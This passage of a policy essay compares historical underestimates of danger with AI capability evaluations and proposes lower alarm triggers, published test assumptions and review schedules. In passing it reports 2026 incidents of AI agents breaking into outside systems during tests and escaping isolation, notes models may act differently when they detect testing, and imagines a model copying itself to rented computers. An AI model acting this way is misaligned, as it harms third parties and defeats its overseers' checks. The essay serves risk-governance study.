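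Mengesha and colleagues also warn that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold, and that companies under commercial pressure tend to abandon voluntary restraint. They argue that governments should have the power to check and enforce companies' commitments. Even an enforced if-then rule covers only dangers that someone thought to include, and none of the companies' thresholds dealt with agents attacking third parties during a test.

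### Planning for many possible futures

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them according to likelihood and impact. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans for it did not allow for Covid-19's spread by people without symptoms. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a yearly probability below 1 in 100,000. A new danger from AI can fall outside both limits simply because nobody knows how to estimate it.

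Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do. Planners might imagine that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers, then ask who would notice, which department would take charge, and whether anyone could legally force the company renting out the computers to shut them down. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely the event is.

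Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to four groups of threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. To vary the scenarios, they used three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario in each group to match each of the eight possible combinations. They then judged whether a given government capability would apply in each scenario, whether it could be ready in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

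A government can use different rules to choose capabilities from these ratings. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious harm. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under that rule and most of the others. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, getting institutions to act together qualified in 4% of scenarios. Restricting the use of a model qualified in 32%, the highest share.

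The ratings rest on too little evidence to guide spending. The small research team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two people rating each, and describes the rankings as tentative. The method also relies more on judgements about likelihood than it seems to. Counting every scenario equally gives a far-fetched one as much influence as a probable one, and the researchers chose the more severe scenario when several fitted. For now, the more useful result may be that most of the capabilities they examined would not be ready in time unless a government had already prepared them.

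Few governments have done so for AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment may have missed confidential arrangements, and it cannot show how well any of the arrangements would work in practice. In September, eight weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Britain announced its plan for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

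## What the cases share and where AI differs

A government team that responds to AI incidents will depend on other people's estimates of the danger. The table compares the estimates in the earlier cases and how much each error mattered.

| Case | First estimate | Later estimate | Ratio | Who held the data | What triggered action | Would a correct number have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
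| Gulf oil spill, 2010 | 5,000 barrels a day | About 60,000 | 12 | BP | Failed attempts to stop the well | Closing the well, by perhaps two weeks; the surface clean-up, little |
| Space Shuttle, 1986 | 1 in 100,000 per flight (managers) | About 1 in 12 | 8,000 | NASA and its contractor | Loss of Challenger | A better average, probably not; an estimate for a cold launch, possibly |
| Covid-19 in Britain, March 2020 | Doubling every 5–7 days | Every 3–4 days | About 2 in a week's growth | Health service and government | New case and hospital figures | Yes, by several days, perhaps a week |
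| Ozone layer, 1980s | 2–4% eventual loss worldwide | Almost 50% in spring at one Antarctic station | Not comparable | Scientists in several countries | Growing CFC use and, by some accounts, the ozone hole | Perhaps, by a year or two |
| Swine flu, 1976 | "Strong possibility" of an epidemic | No epidemic | Too high | Health officials and their advisers | The officials' warning | Making the vaccine, probably not; giving it to everyone at once, perhaps |
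| METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 11.3 hours | 71 hours or more under other scoring rules | 6 or more, unsettled | OpenAI and METR | No action followed | Probably not |
| AISI's cyber trend, 2025–2026 | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | About 2 in a year's growth | AISI | Tests of particular models | Developers, no; network defenders, possibly |
| AI help with biology, 2024–2026 | No significant advantage in planning | 1.4 times the success in a laboratory (0.74 to 2.62) | Unknown | Developers and researchers | Doubt about whether models were safe | No, developers had already acted |
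| Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | None for attacks on outsiders | Several break-ins | None | Developers | The break-ins | Yes, if it had covered this particular risk |

The size of the error is a poor guide to how much it mattered. The shuttle managers' risk estimate was thousands of times too low, yet a realistic average would probably not have stopped the launch. SAGE's doubling time was too long by a factor of less than two, but it probably delayed restrictions by several days because their timing depended on it.

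Investigators studied most of these cases because something had gone wrong. The table is therefore useful for finding where an explanation fails, but not for estimating how common such errors are.

### Parts that nobody measured

Many low estimates leave something out, which amounts to counting it as zero. The first official flow estimate in the Gulf left out one of the two leaks, and Britain's case count left out people who had not been tested. The ozone forecasts left out chemistry that scientists already knew in theory. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt writes in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) that they did not include it because they did not think it was important.

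The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, knew in 2007 that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than its models predicted. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) report in *Climate change prediction* that the IPCC considered estimating the ice flow by simpler methods, or calling its projected range of sea-level rise a probable lower bound. Instead it assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, and published a range of 18 to 59 cm by 2100 with a caveat. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

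An estimate can omit something and still come close to the right total. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* adds that the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Other parts of the projection must therefore have been about 1 cm too high, which offset part of that error.

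Challenger fits this explanation worst, because NASA had examined the damage to the seals on earlier flights and accepted it.

### Reasons to prefer a low figure

BP's liability depended on the volume of oil spilled, NASA had a launch schedule to keep, and an AI developer can lose customers if it holds back a model. These are all motives to understate danger, but a motive may not be the cause of a low estimate. The estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, for example, came from a government scientist's warning, not from BP. BP's control of the video probably did more to keep the official estimate low than any figure it supplied.

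Covid-19 is the hardest case to explain by self-interest. SAGE's members had no obvious interest in a long doubling time, yet they used one that was too long. AISI does not sell AI models, but its December 2025 trend also proved too slow. Independent estimators have less reason to understate a danger, but they can still rely on old data or a poor test.

### Fear of seeming alarmist

Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists lean towards low estimates because they prize restraint as a scientific value, a tendency the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Brysse and colleagues think that scientists fear overpredicting a danger more than underpredicting it, since a general fear of being wrong would lead to errors in both directions.

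Their main evidence comes from comparing IPCC projections with what happened. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Temperatures rose within the projected range, towards its upper end. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, is a counterexample because it projected more warming and faster sea level rise than occurred.

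Scientists can face public criticism for a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chlorine levels justified concern, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole with Farman, suggested in a 2009 interview that scientists' best guesses had often been more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports.

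A group can also produce a low estimate without anyone being afraid. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* describes a group in which most scientists think the answer lies between 1 and 10, but some think it could be as high as 100. If the group reports only what all its members accept, it will report 1 to 10. The flow-rate group in the Gulf did much the same when it published the only range consistent with all three of its methods.

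Schmidt calls the evidence for a fear of drama "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. He also points to scientists who made dramatic predictions on weak grounds, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. In a comment on the post, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that such scientists are exceptions and risk ridicule from colleagues. Schmidt's explanation fits the IPCC's 2007 decision at least as well as a fear of drama does, since the IPCC kept the contributions it could calculate and made no forecast of the one it couldn't.

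Evidence from the reporting of climate science also counts against a general reluctance to alarm. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. They compared the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and the policymaker summaries with newspaper coverage. At both stages, they found a shift towards the more severe end of the source, though within the IPCC's accepted ranges. This does not show that the technical ranges were right, so scientists may still have understated the danger earlier.

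The 1976 swine flu case fits the "least drama" hypothesis worst. Under that hypothesis, experts who fear seeming alarmist would sound calmer in public than in private, but the warning that reached the White House was more alarming than the odds the advisers gave in private. The SAGE case fits better, because the published version of its 13 March minutes was milder than the sensitive version.

### Waiting for certainty

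In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany. In neighbouring Luxembourg, they were the country's costliest disaster on record, flooding more than 6,500 homes and causing over €145 million in damage. *Signals without action* (Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what Luxembourg's authorities could have known and when they acted from official documents, weather data and public messages.

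Forecasters run a weather model many times to see how widely the results vary. From 7 July, some runs predicted very heavy rain over Luxembourg a week ahead. The Extreme Forecast Index, which compares such runs with the model's normal range of weather, passed 0.5 (a moderate signal) by 9 July and reached 0.8 (a very strong one) by 11 July.

The index had no role in Luxembourg's alert rules. A red rain alert required more than 80 mm of rain in 24 hours, or 45 mm in six, at a single weather station at the airport. Forecasts for that station stayed below these limits. On 14 July it recorded 74.2 mm in 12 hours, breaking its daily record since 1947, but the rain alert stayed at orange. A station about 12 km away recorded 105.8 mm in 24 hours, but its readings did not count under the rules.

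The water agency issued a red flood alert at 17:20 UTC that day, when several rivers were already flooding. The national Crisis Unit first met at midnight, more than six hours later. If the 11 July signal justified preparations, the response lag was about three days, and almost all of it was decision lag.

Da Costa and colleagues blame the rules more than the forecasters. In an article republished by the University of Reading, Da Costa accepts that thresholds clarify who is in charge and prevent unnecessary disruption. But he argues that they also make institutions wait for certainty, although forecasts are least certain when there is most time to prepare. *Rethinking the Threats to Scientific Balance in Contexts of Litigation and Regulation* describes a similar habit among regulators, who tend to ask whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a rule but rarely ask whether they know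 enough to expose the public to the risk.

An earlier alert might not have been enough in Luxembourg, where the government's phone app failed to deliver a scheduled warning because a security certificate had expired. In Germany, which issued red alerts on 13 July, more than a third of surveyed residents said they had received no alert.

The ozone treaty is the clearest exception to this explanation. Governments agreed to cut CFCs before they had evidence that these chemicals had caused the ozone hole. Anthropic and OpenAI also introduced stricter safeguards for biology before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous.

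### How AI differs

The oil flow in the Gulf hardly changed while officials corrected their estimate, whereas AI capabilities keep growing, though more slowly than an epidemic spreads. With a doubling time of four months, a year's delay means an eightfold increase. Even a careful study can be out of date by the time it is published, as the laboratory trial of novices was.

AI developers run most tests and decide who else may run them. BP had similar control over its video, but once the company released it, anyone with the right method could estimate the flow. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without continued access to it. They may also need a version without the usual safeguards, and developers have good reason to tightly restrict access to that version.

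An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that engineers measuring an oil leak do not have. Barnett and Thiergart discuss using further training to bring out a model's full ability. This might work for known software flaws, because testers can supply examples, but it would not work for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. They also warn that a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the simpler ability meant to serve as an early sign of it, if the same change in training produced both.

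Testing AI has advantages too, because developers can run the same test many times and repeat it on each new model, whereas NASA had only 24 safe flights to learn from before the Challenger disaster. Frequent testing produces new results sooner, but it does not correct an error that every test shares, such as AISI's low token limit.

Some AI developers have taken precautions while still unsure about a risk, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. NASA's managers, by contrast, wanted proof of danger before they would delay the Challenger launch. But the AI companies adopted these precautions voluntarily and can change their policies.

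A developer can also withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers. Nobody had a comparable way to stop the Macondo blowout or the spread of the coronavirus. Withdrawal does not undo harm already done, and it does not work on open-weight models or stolen copies. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart reported that experts thought determined states could steal the leading models.

AI capability scores are also further from the harm than most of the estimates in the other cases. Barrels of oil and infections are close to the damage, while a time horizon measures skill. A score can therefore be too low without anyone having understated the risk. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test about laboratory problems when it can really answer 60% of the questions. The danger is not necessarily twice as great, because a novice with better answers may still fail in the laboratory, as most participants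 in the trial did.

Evaluations can also understate a risk when every capability score is correct. The harm in the 2026 break-ins depended on what the agents tended to do and on faults in the systems meant to isolate them. A more accurate score for hacking skill would not have measured either.

### What might help

Publishing an upper estimate beside a lower bound would probably have helped in the Gulf, where the flow-rate group's unpublished maximums would have weakened the case for trying the top kill. But a high estimate is of little use unless someone has to plan for it. British ministers had an alarming worst case in January 2020 and still lost most of February.

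For AI, an upper estimate has to come from judgement, because a test cannot provide one. METR's three calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol covered too wide a range to be useful for most planning. Testers could instead give the probability that a model has crossed a particular threshold. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, suggests that scientists describe how likely the different values are and decision-makers choose how cautious to be. In 1976 officials could not make that choice properly because their advisers had not given them the odds.

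Stating assumptions is cheap and makes errors easier to find. If officials in the Gulf had published the note behind the 5,000-barrel estimate, engineers could have questioned its unexplained plume speed before they saw any video. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review them. For an existing model, they list three:

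- testers have considered every important way the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones
- testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, including that a warning sign will appear early enough for testers to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, and that development should stop where the justification is inadequate. Applied strictly, their rule could halt much advanced AI development immediately. Developers could publish the list of assumptions without accepting that rule. The list would still miss any assumption nobody had noticed, and evidence is lacking that such lists improve decisions about AI.

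Opening data to outsiders has better historical support. Estimates of the oil flow improved quickly once BP released its video, and access to Anthropic's unreleased models led METR to a higher estimate of the company's acceleration than Anthropic's own. But outsiders also make mistakes, and publishing everything could help attackers or competitors. Giving several independent teams access to sensitive results avoids some of that risk, provided they can publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

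### The price of a safety margin

Luxembourg's experience supports setting a trigger below the danger level, because preparations take time. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* modelled activities that might push an ecosystem past a tipping point. In most of the situations it considered, caution cost less than pushing close to an uncertain limit, though this result depends on the model's costs and probabilities.

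The lag formula shows how low a trigger has to be. If the danger level is T, the test shows 1/k of the true value, and safeguards take L months to put in place, the alarm should go off when the test reads

T ÷ (k × 2^(L/D)),

where D is the doubling time. In the earlier worked example, where T is 100, k is 4, and L and D are both four months, the trigger is 12.5. But testers may not know whether k is 4 or whether the test is accurate, which would make k equal to 1. A trigger of 50 would be low enough for an accurate test.

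Low triggers cause more false alarms because some abilities stop improving before they become dangerous. If 100 abilities each have a true level of 12.5 and a one-in-five chance of levelling off for good before each doubling, about 51 will complete the three doublings needed to reach the danger level of 100 (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The table shows when safeguards would be ready for the abilities that set off the alarm.

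| Trigger reading | If the test is accurate (k = 1) | If the test shows a quarter (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months late, no false alarms | 12 months late, no false alarms, 18 dangers missed |
| 50 | On time, 13 false alarms | 8 months late, no false alarms, 10 dangers missed |
| 25 | 4 months early, 29 false alarms | 4 months late, no false alarms |
| 12.5 | 8 months early, 49 false alarms | On time, 13 false alarms |

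If both values of k are equally likely, lowering the trigger from 50 to 12.5 adds about 24 false alarms on average. It also removes about 164 months of unprotected danger (half of 41 abilities × 8 months) and catches the dangers that the higher trigger would have missed. The lower trigger is worthwhile if a false alarm is less harmful than about seven months without protection from a real danger. This comparison leaves out the burden of introducing safeguards eight months early for the 51 real dangers when the test is accurate. The probabilities are invented, but a developer could replace them with its own estimates.

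The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Extra monitoring does relatively little harm, while mass vaccination against swine flu had a rare but serious side effect. A false alarm can also delay the response to the next danger if it makes people slower to issue or believe a warning, as NASA's reaction to the 1992 criticism suggests. A developer can reduce these harms by starting with measures that are easy to reverse and keeping the most disruptive ones for a higher threshold.

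Scheduled reviews further reduce the burden of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, because they give people a set time to lift them. *The new normal*, on restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that extreme caution is defensible when information is lacking, but not once new information shows it to be excessive. The ozone treaty offers some evidence that reviews also help governments tighten weak rules, although governments were under other pressures to do so.

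Mengesha and colleagues suggest revisiting plans whenever conditions reach signposts agreed beforehand. Fixed review dates are still useful in case measurements fail to show that a signpost has been reached. Da Costa and colleagues recommend that Luxembourg also review its response automatically after any event with a large enough impact, and include independent experts. For AI, the fixed dates need to be close together. If capability doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold in six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024 for its full assessments.
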